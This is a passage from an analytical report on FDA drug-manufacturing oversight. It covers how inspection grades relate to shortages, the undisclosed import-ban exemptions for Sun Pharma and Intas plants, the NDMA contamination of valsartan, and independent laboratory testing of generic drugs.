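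FDA might also send its most experienced investigators to the plants it worries about most. If those investigators give more OAIs, plants with strict investigators would be worse to begin with and have more shortages, which would hide some of the benefit of strict enforcement.

Ranking the inspection outcomes takes more evidence than establishing the basic result. A stricter investigator moves some plants from NAI (no action indicated) to VAI (voluntary action indicated) and others from VAI to OAI (official action indicated). To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers need at least two sources of variation that affect the grades differently. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than the exact figures of 77.2% and 96.4%.

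### Why the studies disagree

The new result is compatible with GAO's report, although the Gies article describes it as refuting the report. GAO reported an association and warned that bad manufacturing might explain it, much as in the invented example. The studies also measured different things.

| Study | What it followed | Measure of enforcement | Shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Two groups of injectable drugs, 2012–2014 | Warning letter to at least one plant making the drug | More likely |
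| Stomberg | Monthly national totals, 2005–2012 | Inspections with citations | More frequent |
| Wang and colleagues | Plants, for 12 months after an inspection | Inspection grade | Less likely |

A warning letter is a narrower and more serious measure than an OAI, because FDA can respond to an OAI with something milder. FDA might help most plants by making them fix their problems, but cause shortages at the few that need rebuilding. An instrumental-variable estimate would mainly measure the first effect, and GAO's seven plants would be examples of the second.

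Strict enforcement could also cause shortages at first and prevent them later. Dinerstein writes that manufacturers typically hold two or three months of stock, wholesalers one month and hospitals a few weeks. A line that stops for a month may cause no shortage, while one that stops for a year probably will. Better equipment could then prevent breakdowns for years. But this can't fully reconcile the studies, because the 12-month period Wang and colleagues used should reflect many of the shortages that repairs cause, as well as those they prevent.

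A longer study might find a different kind of harm, because a firm may respond to an OAI by giving up a product. The plant can then have no further shortages of that product, but the drug has one fewer supplier. GAO found that a fall in suppliers was strongly associated with shortages. An OAI could therefore make shortages less likely at the inspected plant but more likely for the drug overall, perhaps years later when one of the remaining suppliers has trouble. To test this, researchers would need to follow each drug across all its manufacturers.

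Sources differ in what they count as a shortage. Stomberg notes that the Utah data include many supply disruptions too minor to appear on the public shortage list of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. FDA's own list includes only drugs it considers medically necessary. *Drug Shortages Prior to and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that about one in seven reports of supply problems was associated with a shortage within six months, and one in 15 with a severe shortage. Injectable drugs were less likely than others to go short after a report, although they make up a large share of the drugs on shortage lists. Enforcement could therefore cause many brief disruptions and still have little effect on what patients receive.

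### Low prices and few suppliers

Enforcement can't explain why one plant's trouble so often becomes a national shortage. In most markets, other firms would raise their prices and produce more. FDA's 2019 task force, quoted in *Chinese whispers*, studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. It found that prices rarely rose after a shortage began, and production typically didn't increase enough to restore supply. The drugs tended to be cheaper than similar drugs that didn't run short, and were more likely to be sterile injectables.

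Stomberg uses the anxiety drug buspirone, which sold for about 3 cents a tablet in 2011 to 2013, to show how little money is involved. At that price, the largest supplier to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, would have had revenue of roughly $6.6 million a year from all its US sales of the drug. If a tenth of that were profit, a $3 million repair would take more than four years to pay for itself. The firm might earn more by spending the money on launching a new generic, since generics usually earn the most in their first years on the market.

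The same reasoning applies before anything goes wrong. Suppose a firm could spend $2 million on maintenance to prevent a 20% chance of a shutdown that would lose it $5 million in profit. The expected loss is $1 million, so the firm saves money by letting the equipment wear out. That makes both a failed inspection and a shortage more likely.

A stoppage is more serious when a drug has few suppliers. The 88 generics in GAO's study had an average of four suppliers in 2013. If one of four equal suppliers stops, the other three have to raise their output by a third to replace its output, whereas with only two suppliers the remaining one has to double its output. Injectables often need dedicated production lines, and even an expedited FDA review of a new manufacturer or process takes at least a year, according to Dinerstein. The average shortage between 2010 and 2015 lasted 418 days.

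But having more suppliers doesn't always help. *Predictors of shortages of opioid analgesics in the US* found that products made by more companies were no less likely to run short, though products from companies with a wide range of opioids were less likely to. The number of suppliers may matter less than whether any of them has spare capacity, and competition between many suppliers can push prices too low for any of them to afford it.

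Higher prices during a shortage might not help much either. In Galdin's model, letting prices rise when supply falls improves patients' access to drugs by only 2% to 5%, far less than penalizing suppliers that fail to deliver does.

Price competition can also make strict enforcement more disruptive when it comes late. Stomberg describes how a manufacturer that risks spending little on quality could undercut more careful rivals and drive them out of the market. If FDA then shuts that manufacturer down, no rivals are left to replace its supply. Inspecting earlier and more often would reduce this risk, because careful firms would still be in business.

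FDA can avoid some shortages by being lenient with plants that make scarce drugs, as it reportedly was when it advised against a pause in production at an Intas plant in India (The Business Standard). Stomberg warns that if manufacturers learn that FDA relaxes its standards whenever supply is at risk, they will stop finding the threat of enforcement credible and have less reason to invest in quality. The incentive would be weakest for firms that are the only supplier of a drug.

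## Import bans and the drugs exempted from them

When FDA bans imports from a foreign plant, it can formally exempt scarce drugs so that they keep reaching American patients. In June 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that FDA had granted these exemptions since at least 2013 and had told the public almost nothing about them.

### How a ban and an exemption work

Import Alert 66-40 consists mostly of the red list, which names foreign plants and their products. FDA can refuse a drug at the border if its manufacturing merely appears to break the GMP rules. It can base that judgment on its own inspection, a remote review of records or an inspection by another country's regulator.

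A listing has no end date, and the repairs and re-inspection needed to end it can take a long time. On FDA's list of June 9, 2026, two former Ranbaxy plants have entries dating from September 2009.

FDA writes any exemptions into the plant's entry on the list. On December 7, 2022, it sent the Indian company Sun Pharma a letter setting out the terms of one group of exemptions. FDA had banned imports of everything from Sun's plant in Halol, Gujarat, except 14 drugs that it considered medically necessary and at risk of shortage. The 14 drugs included treatments for cancer, epilepsy and Parkinson's disease.

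FDA recommended that an independent third party review the manufacturing and test records of every exempted batch and certify the batch. It also called for "triplicate testing" of each batch. If a test gave a failing or unexpected result, Sun was to investigate, have the third party approve the investigation, and notify FDA before releasing the batch. For each injectable drug, Sun also had to commit to three "media fills", in which workers run the filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug and check whether microbes grow in it.

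These checks go well beyond the usual ones, but extra testing, like ordinary testing, can easily miss rare defects. If one vial in a thousand is bad, testing 300 vials instead of 100 raises the chance of finding a bad one only from about 10% to about 26%. Reviewing the records could reveal more, provided nobody has falsified them.

### Rebuilding the list

FDA told ProPublica that it kept no comprehensive list of exemptions. The agency publishes only the current import alert, so an exemption disappears from its website once FDA withdraws it. ProPublica recovered hundreds of old versions of the alert from the Internet Archive and Redica Systems, a company that collects FDA documents. The reporters identified the exempted drugs twice, once with code that searched for keywords and patterns and once with AI, then compared the results and checked each one.

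ProPublica found more than 150 drugs or ingredients that were exempted from import bans, from at least 22 factories. Nearly all the factories were in India, with one in China and one in Hungary, according to the list it published in August 2025.

The total counts a drug once for each factory, and counts tablets and injections of the same drug separately, so the number of different medicines is smaller. The total could also be too low, because the reporters would have missed any exemption added and then removed between two saved copies. It measures permission to ship rather than shipments. Intas, another large Indian manufacturer, told ProPublica that it never sent some of its exempted drugs because FDA found other suppliers.

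### What the complaints can show

ProPublica also searched FDA's adverse event reports for exempted drugs from three plants, Halol and two owned by Intas. It found more than 600 complaints from after the exemptions. These complaints cited about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths. To avoid blaming the wrong medicine, ProPublica counted only reports that named a single main suspect drug.

The complaints gave FDA good reason to investigate. Some describe drugs with a strange smell, taste or residue, which is more likely to come from the factory than from the patient's illness. But like other adverse event reports, they don't prove that the drugs caused the harm, as ProPublica acknowledges, and they don't show how often harm occurred. Nine deaths would be alarming among 10,000 patients but unremarkable among several million, since some of the drugs treat cancer. FDA had also received complaints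 about other manufacturers' versions of some of the same drugs.

Complaints that arrive soon after an exemption also reveal little about it, because they reflect how the plant worked before FDA acted. FDA received one about clonazepam, a sedative made by Intas, in the same month that it exempted the drug. Given the stock that firms hold, the patient had almost certainly taken a tablet made before the ban and before any extra testing.

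Comparing the quality of a plant's drugs before and after a ban would be more informative, but none of the main studies of FDA inspections does this. The comparison would be difficult for most banned plants because their products disappear from the American market. Exempted drugs are still sold there, so researchers could test batches from before the ban, batches made under third-party oversight, and the same drugs from plants that FDA never banned. ProPublica's wider search found more than 8,000 adverse event reports from before and after the bans, but researchers would need sales figures to turn those into rates.

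### Sun Pharma's Halol plant

FDA found violations at Halol in 2014, long before the ban, according to Scott and Gillibrand (2025), two US senators who later questioned the agency about exemptions. Investigators reported more in 2018 and 2019, and Sun received over 700 complaints about what looked like crystals or spider webs in one injectable drug. In December 2019 FDA classified the plant as OAI. This suspended approvals of additional drugs from Halol, and the pandemic delayed the next inspection until 2022, according to Citeline's *Halol Plant Approvals Still On Hold*. Drugs already approved stayed on sale.

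FDA's *Warning Letter 320-23-08* (2023) describes what three investigators found during an unannounced two-week inspection that began in April 2022. A media fill had failed badly in November 2021, but Sun waited more than five months to start recalling the affected batches. Filling equipment had shed fine metal particles into vials of testosterone, and the damaged parts were still on the plant's approved list about two years after Sun had identified them as the cause. Water had also leaked through the ceiling into a room for filling sterile drugs.

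FDA banned imports from the plant on December 7, seven months after the inspection ended, and exempted the 14 drugs at the same time. In its public warning letter, FDA mentioned the ban but not the exemptions. The ban had a fairly small effect on Sun as a whole, because Halol's American sales made up about 3% of the company's total, according to Citeline's *Sun Grapples With Impact Of Halol FDA Import Alert*.

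FDA didn't go back until June 2025, two and a half years after the ban. The inspection report, which ProPublica obtained, listed many faults that had been found before. The plant had not properly investigated bacteria in test vials or dealt with damaged equipment that had put metal particles into drugs. Liquid was dripping through cracks in the ceiling, and what looked like mold was growing where the plant kept samples for testing. Some of the concerns involved drugs that Sun was still sending to the United States, according to a person familiar with the inspection. FDA blacked out the names of the drugs in the public version of the report, so doctors and patients couldn't tell which ones.

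FDA again classified the plant as OAI and kept the ban in place (Singh, *Sun Pharma's Halol plant gets OAI classification from US FDA inspection*). By June 2026 only one exemption remained, for an injectable form of the cancer drug doxorubicin. A month earlier, Sun had recalled a batch of 675 vials of the drug because they contained glass particles. Sun Pharma (2026) said it detected the glass during production and had received no reports of harm. If the batch came from Halol, the extra checks failed to keep it out of hospitals.

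### Intas and the cisplatin shortage

In 2022, investigators described a "cascade of failure" at an Intas plant near Ahmedabad. Workers had torn up test records and poured acid on others in a trash bag. The plant made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug for testicular, bladder, lung and other cancers. Intas halted production after the inspection, although FDA had reportedly advised against it, and by February 2023 the United States was short of the drug.

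The shortage therefore began before FDA had imposed any formal penalty. FDA banned imports from the plant in June 2023 but exempted cisplatin, because a full ban would have kept its cisplatin off the market even after Intas was ready to ship again. In November, FDA also banned imports from a second Intas plant, where investigators had reported that staff routinely manipulated records to hide particles in drugs. The two plants received more than 50 exemptions, the most that ProPublica found for any company.

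| Exempted drugs | At the time of the ban | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun's Halol plant | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Intas's two plants | More than 50 | 24 | 12 |

The figures for June 2026 come from FDA's red list. They include atropine and methotrexate twice, because both Intas plants are allowed to ship them. Cisplatin was still exempt three years after the ban.

FDA withdraws an exemption when it no longer expects a shortage, which probably explains most of the decline. The decline doesn't show that the plants improved, since all three were still under a ban.

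### Risky drugs or no drugs

FDA's main defense of the exemptions is that some patients would otherwise have gone without treatment. Janet Woodcock, who led the agency's drug center for more than two decades and approved many of them, told ProPublica that the alternative might have been to buy from a "totally unknown manufacturer". A former official involved in the decisions called the odds of an unsafe or ineffective drug "tiny", because the plants were testing more often and outsiders were checking the results.

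The case for exempting a drug from an import ban depends partly on how many patients other manufacturers could supply. Suppose a drug saves one in ten of the cancer patients who take it, and an exemption would keep 10,000 patients on the banned plant's version. If a full ban would leave 1,000 patients without the drug, 100 of them would die as a result, so the exemption is better unless defects kill more than 1 in 100 of the patients who take the plant's version. If other manufacturers could supply all but ten patients, the ban would cause only one death, and the exemption would be worse if defects killed more than 1 in 10,000.

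To make this comparison, FDA needed to know how dangerous the exempted drugs were, and critics argue it hardly tried to find out. It didn't routinely test the drugs or search its adverse event reports for patterns of harm. The agency told ProPublica that it chose which drugs to test based on risk, but wouldn't disclose which ones it had tested or the results. Woodcock said testing was expensive, and acknowledged that regular tests would have increased FDA's confidence in the drugs. The European Union, by contrast, requires quality checks within its borders for drugs made in India and China.

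The safeguards also depended on companies that FDA had reason to distrust. The companies hired the third parties themselves, and an outside reviewer can't check destroyed test records. FDA cited Sun's Halol plant in both 2022 and 2025 for failing to investigate unexplained quality problems, a failure that third-party review was supposed to prevent for the exempted drugs. FDA told ProPublica that it required the extra checks, although in its letter to Sun it only "recommended" most of them.

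Exempted drugs can also get less attention from FDA investigators, because plants on import alert are not on the agency's routine inspection list. The Halol plant kept supplying American patients for two and a half years without an FDA visit.

Woodcock defended FDA's silence by saying that the drugs were safe and that the news would have caused "some kind of frenzy" among patients. That worry is reasonable, since someone who suddenly stops taking an epilepsy drug may have a seizure, but it is a weaker reason for not telling Congress. A 2012 law requires FDA to report every year on how it has relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but the agency first mentioned the exemptions in 2024, in one footnote of a 25-page report. Margaret Hamburg, who was commissioner when the practice began, said she would have been disturbed to learn that it was open-ended.

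### Questions from the Senate

In September 2025, Scott and Gillibrand, the leaders of the Senate's aging committee, asked FDA for a complete list of the exemptions since 2020. They also asked how often the drug center had softened a classification that inspectors recommended, and how many companies had held an exemption for over five years without passing a new inspection. ProPublica reported that several House members had raised concerns too.

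The senators' most useful question was about each manufacturer's share of the market for its exempted drugs. An exemption is easy to defend if the banned plant makes 60% of a cancer drug, but if it makes 5%, FDA would have to explain why no other manufacturer could replace that supply.

The following month the senators released a report on American dependence on foreign generics. They also asked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for a briefing on the supply chain, according to Raw Story's *Senators unleash crackdown after feds caught letting banned drug factories ship*.

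FDA's main policy change since then is a rule, proposed in July 2026, that would require more foreign makers of active ingredients to register (RAPS, *FDA proposes rule to ease registration for distributed manufacturers*). The agency also announced a website to track its work on supply-chain transparency (Hagstrom and Mizell, 2026, *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production*). Better records of who makes what would help FDA judge whether it can do without a plant. But the rule covers registration, not exemptions from import bans, and FDA's import alert of June 2026 still recorded those exemptions as brief notes in a very long list.

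### Suppliers that FDA cannot replace

FDA has less leverage over a plant when patients can't manage without its drugs. Suppose a plant earns $100 million a year in profit from American sales, $60 million of it from drugs that few others make. A full ban costs the owner $100 million a year, but a ban that exempts those drugs costs only $40 million. If repairs cost $80 million, they pay for themselves in less than a year under the full ban and in two years under the partial one. The owner still gains by making the repairs, but the exemption weakens the incentive, as Stomberg warned.

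It is hard to tell how much this has mattered in practice. Halol was still failing inspections two and a half years into a ban with exemptions, but full bans don't reliably produce repairs either. The two former Ranbaxy plants have no exemptions on the current list and are still banned after almost 17 years. Wockhardt received exemptions in 2013 and still had banned factories in 2025. That July, it announced that it would stop making generics for the American market. ProPublica writes that most of the factories on its list were no longer banned by August 2025, but its company notes show that 10 of the 17 companies still had at least one banned factory.

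FDA helped create this dependence. It has granted Sun more than 250 approvals for generic drugs since the late 2000s, while its inspectors reported violations at the company's plants. The law allowed FDA to refuse applications from companies with poor records, but Woodcock said the agency feared lawsuits. Peter Baker, a former FDA inspector, told ProPublica that the companies "grew to be monsters and now we can't go back."

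FDA has more leverage before it approves a drug than after patients rely on it. If it refuses a new generic from a troubled plant, nobody loses a medicine they already take. But the drug will have one fewer supplier if there is a shortage.

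## What laboratory tests find that inspections miss

When the FDA let Sun and Intas keep shipping scarce drugs from banned plants, it relied on extra tests to catch bad batches. How well tests can make up for a badly run factory depends on what is wrong with the drug.

| Defect | Inspecting the factory | Testing the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ingredient or dose throughout a batch | May reveal that staff skip checks | Works, if the laboratory tests for it |
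| A few contaminated vials in a large batch | May reveal the leak or poor technique behind them | Usually misses them |
| Forged or discarded test records | Can expose them, especially without notice | Can only contradict the record |
| Harmful by-product of the plant's normal chemistry | Rarely works | Works if somebody looks for it or follows up an odd result |
| Approved recipe that releases the drug too fast | Misses it, since the plant may follow the recipe perfectly | Works |
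| Damage in shipping or storage after the drug leaves the plant | Misses it | Works, if the laboratory samples late enough |

Inspections and laboratory tests can both miss a harmful by-product for years. This happened with valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that millions of people take. In July 2018 the FDA announced that some versions of the drug contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen.

### How a carcinogen got into valsartan

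Zhejiang Huahai, a large Chinese manufacturer, made valsartan's active ingredient for other drug companies. One step uses sodium azide, which is toxic, so the manufacturer has to destroy whatever is left over, which it can do with sodium nitrite. In November 2011, Huahai approved a new solvent to increase its yield and lower its costs, according to FDA's warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018). FDA blacked out the solvent's name, but European regulators later concluded that sodium nitrite reacts with the solvent dimethylformamide to form NDMA, according to *‘Please pay attention’* (Edney, 2022).

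The risk to each patient was small. FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, there would eventually be one extra case of cancer among them. The European estimate was about one in 3,000. *Price and Quality in the Generic Pharmaceutical Market* (Teasdale, Light and Schulman, 2022) applied both figures to the 12 million recalled bottles of valsartan and related drugs, and estimated 31 to 83 extra cases.

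Their result implies that each bottle held 30 days of pills. Twelve million bottles would supply about 250,000 people for four years, and 250,000 divided by 8,000 is 31. This calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that every bottle contained the worst-case amount of NDMA. But it also leaves out the pills that patients took before the recalls.

### What FDA's investigators had found

FDA had inspected Huahai several times. Huahai's managers later noted that inspections in 2010 and 2014 had found no violations. The 2014 inspection came after the change of solvent. Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA flagged GMP concerns at valsartan maker’s plants in two 483s* (2018) reports that investigators made four observations in November 2016, but at a different Huahai plant, so that visit provides little evidence about valsartan.

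The important FDA inspection of the Linhai plant that made the valsartan ingredient was in May 2017. The first of three observations on the Form 483 was that the plant had poor controls over its laboratory instruments and did not investigate anomalies in its tests (FDAnews' *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2017)). Staff had also retested batches without investigating the first result (Brennan's *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (2018)).

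The investigator's full report, which Bloomberg obtained through a records request, was more alarming. According to *How a Tainted Heart Drug Made in China Slipped Past the FDA* (2019), the investigator found that Huahai had left failing results out of its official records and entered passing ones instead. Some of the omitted tests had flagged impurities that the company never tried to identify. The investigator recommended a warning letter.

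Four months later, managers at FDA headquarters overruled the recommendation and let Huahai correct the problems itself. They cited the two clean inspections and said the disputed results had not affected the final products. Bloomberg doesn't give the formal classification, but the outcome fits FDA's definition of VAI. An OAI would normally have led to a warning letter.

A warning letter might have led to the discovery of the NDMA a year earlier, since firms that receive one often have to undergo a rigorous review of their testing methods. This is far from certain, because the report did not name the drugs with unidentified impurities, and valsartan may not have been among them. Huahai could probably also have kept selling its existing products while it made corrections.

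### Who found the NDMA

Novartis, a customer of Huahai and the developer of the original brand of valsartan, found the problem in June 2018 while routinely checking Huahai's ingredient for leftover solvents. It used chromatography, a common method in drug laboratories that separates the chemicals in a sample and plots them as a series of peaks, and saw a peak it couldn't explain. Huahai received the complaint on June 6, and one of its subsidiaries told FDA on June 19.

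Huahai had already seen the same peak in its own tests. It told FDA's investigators that it had dismissed the peak as noise. At least one unidentified peak also appeared in the same area in test batches from 2012.

At least one scientist at the company may have known more. In July 2017, two months after the FDA inspection, Jinsheng Lin emailed managers about another heart drug and compared an impurity in it to the NDMA "that occurs in valsartan when quenched with sodium nitrite". Patients' lawsuits made the email public. Huahai's lawyer says the company couldn't have known from the email alone that its valsartan process would form a carcinogen, and that the translation from Chinese is difficult.

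FDA changed its account of whether anyone could have caught the NDMA contamination in valsartan. In August 2018 its commissioner and the head of its drug center wrote that the risk "would not have been identified on an inspection" (Gottlieb and Woodcock, in *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation*). Manufacturers didn't expect NDMA, so they didn't test for it and had no results for an investigator to read. Three months later, FDA told Huahai in a warning letter that the company might have found signs of NDMA if it had investigated further. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* points out the conflict.

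The two positions are partly compatible. An investigator looking for an NDMA test would have found none, but one who asked about unexplained peaks could have found a lead. The investigator in 2017 did criticize the plant for ignoring unexplained results, the habit that let the contamination continue, but it was a customer's test that detected the contamination.

Knowing about the NDMA also helped inspectors find more problems at the next inspection. The FDA returned to the plant in July 2018 and made 11 observations, up from three the year before (Brennan 2018, *Third Form 483 Surfaces for China Company at Center of Valsartan Contamination*). Some of the increase may be because the visit lasted nearly two weeks instead of five days.

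Huahai had concluded that only one of its valsartan processes was affected, but FDA's laboratory then found NDMA in batches from another process that didn't use the suspect solvent. FDA also published its test method, and the recalls spread to other manufacturers. By the end of August 2018, the recalls covered more than half of the valsartan products on the American market. FDA banned imports from Huahai's plant that September and lifted the ban in 2021.

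The recalls don't seem to have made this class of drugs hard to get. Teasdale and colleagues used Medicaid prescriptions from early 2018 to early 2021 to compare the class with a similar class of blood-pressure drugs that had no such recalls. Prescriptions rose 156% in the recalled class and 64% in the other, while prices rose 7% and 13%. These totals might not show a shortage of valsartan itself, because patients could switch to a related drug. Valsartan also had 13 other ingredient makers supplying the American market, so the result may not apply to a drug like cisplatin, where one plant made half the supply.

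### The eye drops that nobody had checked

The eye drops linked to four deaths in 2023 were a different kind of failure, because before the outbreak FDA had never inspected the Indian plant that made them. The drops were a non-prescription product sold without an approved application, so no approval decision could have prompted a visit. Public health investigators discovered the problem by tracing a rare drug-resistant infection from patient to patient.

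An inspection would have had a better chance here than with valsartan. An earlier team could have seen the poor contamination controls that FDA found after the outbreak, even without knowing which microbe to look for. (The later team did have the advantage of knowing that people had died.)

Testing would have been a weaker safeguard if only a few bottles in each batch had been contaminated, for the same reason that it misses rare bad tablets.

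### What the testing programs find

Results from testing programs vary enormously, mostly because the programs choose different products and look for different faults.

| Program | Samples or products | Failed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FDA tests of imports, fiscal 2022 | 967 | 61% |
| FDA tests of COVID-19 products, fiscal 2022 | 345 | 66% |
| FDA's drug quality sampling program, fiscal 2022 | 66 | 14% |
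| FDA study of hard-to-make drugs, 2020 | 252 | None |
| FDA study of benzene in aerosols | 189 | None |
| FDA study of toxic solvents in cold medicines | Just over 160 | None |
| Defense Department project, 2026 | 359 | 15% |

In fiscal 2022, 57.5% of all the samples FDA tested failed, up from 16% two years earlier (RAPS's *FDA’s drug quality report card details enforcement*). European Pharmaceutical Review reports FDA's warning that this figure does not represent the overall quality of marketed drugs. Nearly 600 of the 892 failures involved undeclared drugs and ingredients shipped to customers (Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of active pharmaceutical ingredients made overseas*). Many of the COVID-19 products were hand sanitizers. The 14% failure rate in the drug quality program is closer to what a patient might care about, but it reflects only nine failures, and FDA says it chooses what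 to test based on risk.

FDA's study of hard-to-make drugs (Fisher and colleagues, 2020) is more reassuring about ordinary prescriptions. All 252 samples met American standards for consistent dosage and for dissolution, the rate at which a pill releases its drug. This is good evidence that manufacturers can make these drugs properly, but neither test would have detected the NDMA in valsartan.

The benzene study also had a narrow purpose. The highest level it found was 1.0 part per million, in an antiperspirant, which is half the usual limit of 2 parts per million (FDA's *FY2025 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*). Someone who uses 10 grams a day of a product at the limit is exposed to 20 micrograms of benzene a day, which FDA associates with one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. FDA ran the tests in fiscal 2023 and 2024, after recalls had begun in 2021 and it had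 told manufacturers to check at-risk products. The low results may mean that the recalls worked, so they don't show that the earlier alarm was false.

The study of the two toxic solvents, diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, covered products from 120 sites. If FDA had picked the products at random, finding no failures in 160 would rule out a contamination rate above about 2% with 95% confidence. But if 1% of products were contaminated, a sample of that size would still contain no failures about one time in five. These solvents can kill children, so even a 1% rate would be far too high. FDA therefore also needs manufacturers to follow its recommendation to test every container of the risky ingredients.

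### The military's test of 25 medicines

The Defense Department's project looks for a wider range of faults than the others. The military's medical university hired Valisure, a private laboratory in Connecticut, to test essential medicines. Valisure bought products from wholesalers and measured their dosage, dissolution, and levels of carcinogens, bacterial toxins and toxic elements such as lead. An expert panel then rated each supplier's version of each drug green, yellow or red.

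Valisure's co-founder testified that 72% of the 359 versions were green and 15% were red (Clark-Joseph 2026, *Testimony of Adam Clark-Joseph*). The detailed results for the first 13 drugs vary widely from drug to drug. None of the 7 versions of magnesium sulfate was red, compared with 5 of the 19 versions of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and 4 of the 12 versions of tacrolimus, which prevents organ transplant rejection. The main concerns were heavy metals and pills that dissolved too fast or too slowly.

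A red rating means "major quality concerns", not that the drug is illegal. According to Valisure's summary, the project isn't intended to measure regulatory compliance or clinical effectiveness. Clark-Joseph argues that buyers should prefer a cleaner product even when every version is legal. Every red drug may therefore have met FDA's standards, so the 15% can't be read as a failure rate for FDA inspections.

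Tacrolimus is the best example of a drug with a fault that inspectors could miss. Valisure found that some generic versions dissolved too quickly. FDA had received many complaints, and after 11 years it completed a clinical study that found the generic was not equivalent to the brand. An investigator could have watched the plant make every capsule exactly as approved without learning this. Clark-Joseph says Valisure reached the same conclusion in weeks, but the comparison is slightly unfair because a dissolution test shows how a drug behaves in laboratory equipment. It took a study in people to show that the difference carried over to patients.

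### The dispute over outside testing

In *Substandard Generic Drugs*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2026, Schulman and Kellermann call on FDA to stop claiming that all generics are equally safe and effective, because it can't verify this without testing them. They want FDA to encourage tests by independent accredited laboratories. They cite a study in which 7 of 15 generic versions of methylphenidate, an attention-deficit drug, exceeded FDA's safety threshold for nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA.

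They also argue that inspections are too rare, citing a 2022 GAO finding that FDA had not inspected 61% of foreign plants in the previous five years. The pandemic pause in inspections inflated that figure. On June 3, Clark-Joseph told the Senate's aging committee that the lack of independent testing encourages manufacturers to make products "just good enough to minimize regulatory scrutiny".

FDA replied to its critics five days after the hearing, without naming them. It said that generics must meet the same quality standards as brand-name drugs, wherever companies make them, and that anecdotes can leave out important context. FDA had taken a similar position in 2019, when its leaders called press reports about inferior generics "seriously flawed" (Brennan (2019), in *FDA Defends its Efforts to Ensure Generic Drug Quality*).

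As in the dispute over Indian generics, a drug's approval can't show whether the bottle in the pharmacy still meets the approval standards years later, or whether some versions exceed them by more than others.

In 2019 FDA criticized Valisure's test of the heartburn drug ranitidine (Zantac) because it heated the samples enough to create NDMA. FDA found much less NDMA with a lower-temperature method, though some products still exceeded the safe limit. In 2020 FDA asked companies to withdraw the drug after finding that NDMA could build up in storage. Valisure had greatly overestimated the amount in the pills, but it was right that ranitidine was unstable.

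The generic manufacturers' trade group, AAM (2026), objects more broadly that untargeted testing by methods regulators don't accept could produce misleading results and distract from real problems. False alarms do add up, since five tests that each wrongly flag 1% of good products will together flag about 5%. Valisure therefore had other laboratories confirm its red results, which should remove most random errors. Confirmation wouldn't remove an error in the method itself, because a second laboratory that overheated ranitidine would have found the NDMA too.

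Valisure sells testing and stands to gain from a rule requiring it, just as AAM's members would bear much of the cost. One of Valisure's founders, David Light, also wrote the 2022 article on valsartan with Schulman. This is a reason to check the results. FDA could do so cheaply by buying the red-rated drugs and an equal number of green-rated ones, then having a laboratory that doesn't know the ratings test them all by official methods. Comparing the ratings with the plants' inspection grades would be just as useful, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

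### What a pass can certify

A test result covers only the properties that the laboratory measured. The laboratory can apply it to the rest of the batch only by assuming that the plant mixed the ingredients evenly and picked the sample fairly, and to next month's batch only by assuming that the plant won't change its process. Somebody has to examine the factory to check these assumptions.

A clean inspection is evidence that a plant follows its procedures and keeps honest records, so it applies to many batches, including some the plant hasn't made yet. But it can't establish that the procedures produce a safe drug. Huahai's process, for example, formed NDMA when the staff carried it out as intended.

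More testing would help, but it couldn't realistically cover the whole market. At 66 samples a year, FDA's drug quality program would need more than 200 years to test each of the 14,753 approved generic applications once. Schulman and Kellermann recommend Europe's more systematic approach, in which a network of official laboratories can take samples at any point in a drug's life, including during inspections. But a laboratory running a standard list of tests will usually find only what those tests look for. Contaminated valsartan was on sale in Europe too, and Novartis was the first to find the NDMA in it.

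Inspections and laboratory tests are more useful when one directs the other. Schulman and Kellermann suggest that FDA use test results to decide which plants to inspect first. Investigators could also choose what to test. After the May 2017 visit to Huahai, FDA could have collected samples of the plant's main products and looked for impurities that the company had left unidentified. FDA had no NDMA test for valsartan at the time, so its chemists would have had to identify an unknown peak, as Novartis did a year later.

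## FDA's attempts to measure and reward quality

Inspections and laboratory tests can identify well-made drugs, but they do more to encourage manufacturers to produce them if buyers will pay extra for quality. Patients can't easily do so, because American pharmacies can replace one company's generic with another's without telling them and don't usually reveal the manufacturer before the sale. According to Twum, a root cause of drug shortages is that the market doesn't reward manufacturers for mature quality systems.

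This can drive careful plants out of the market. Suppose a careful plant makes a tablet for 5 cents and a careless one makes it for 4 cents. A buyer who could tell them apart would pay up to 6 cents for the careful plant's tablet and 4.5 cents for the other. A buyer who can't, and who thinks half of all plants are careful, will pay up to 5.25 cents for either. At that price, the careless plant makes five times as much profit per tablet as the careful one. If only a quarter of plants are careful, a tablet is worth 4.875 cents to the buyer on average. That is less than it costs a careful plant to make, so the careful plants leave the market.

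Professional buyers might be able to prevent this. Wholesalers and pharmacies form large purchasing groups that choose suppliers for nearly all American generics and have the staff to study recalls and inspection results.

### What buyers punish

In the University of Pennsylvania dissertation *In Defense of the Middleman*, Ishitani (2025) examined how these buyers responded to the recalls and inspection results that FDA disclosed from 2000 to 2022. Ishitani linked these disclosures to a large insurer's prescription claims for 10,199 drugs. A "drug" here means one manufacturer's version of a medicine, such as Teva's atorvastatin tablets.

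The basic method compares drugs that had been recalled with drugs whose first recall came later. In words, the equation is

purchases = drug effect + year effect + β × (1 after the drug's first recall, 0 before) + error

The drug effect accounts for lasting differences between drugs, and the year effect accounts for changes across the whole market. β then measures how purchases changed after a recall. Ishitani used the logarithm of prescriptions, so a β of −0.92 would mean a fall of 60%, because exp(−0.92) is about 0.4.

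Prescriptions of a recalled drug fell by 60% on average. Ishitani notes that this percentage may be too high because the claims cover only part of each drug's sales. The share of pharmacies buying the drug, which the data measure better, fell by 43%. The losses lasted up to ten years, although the average supply contract lasted less than a year and a half, so stock running out during the recall can't be the only cause.

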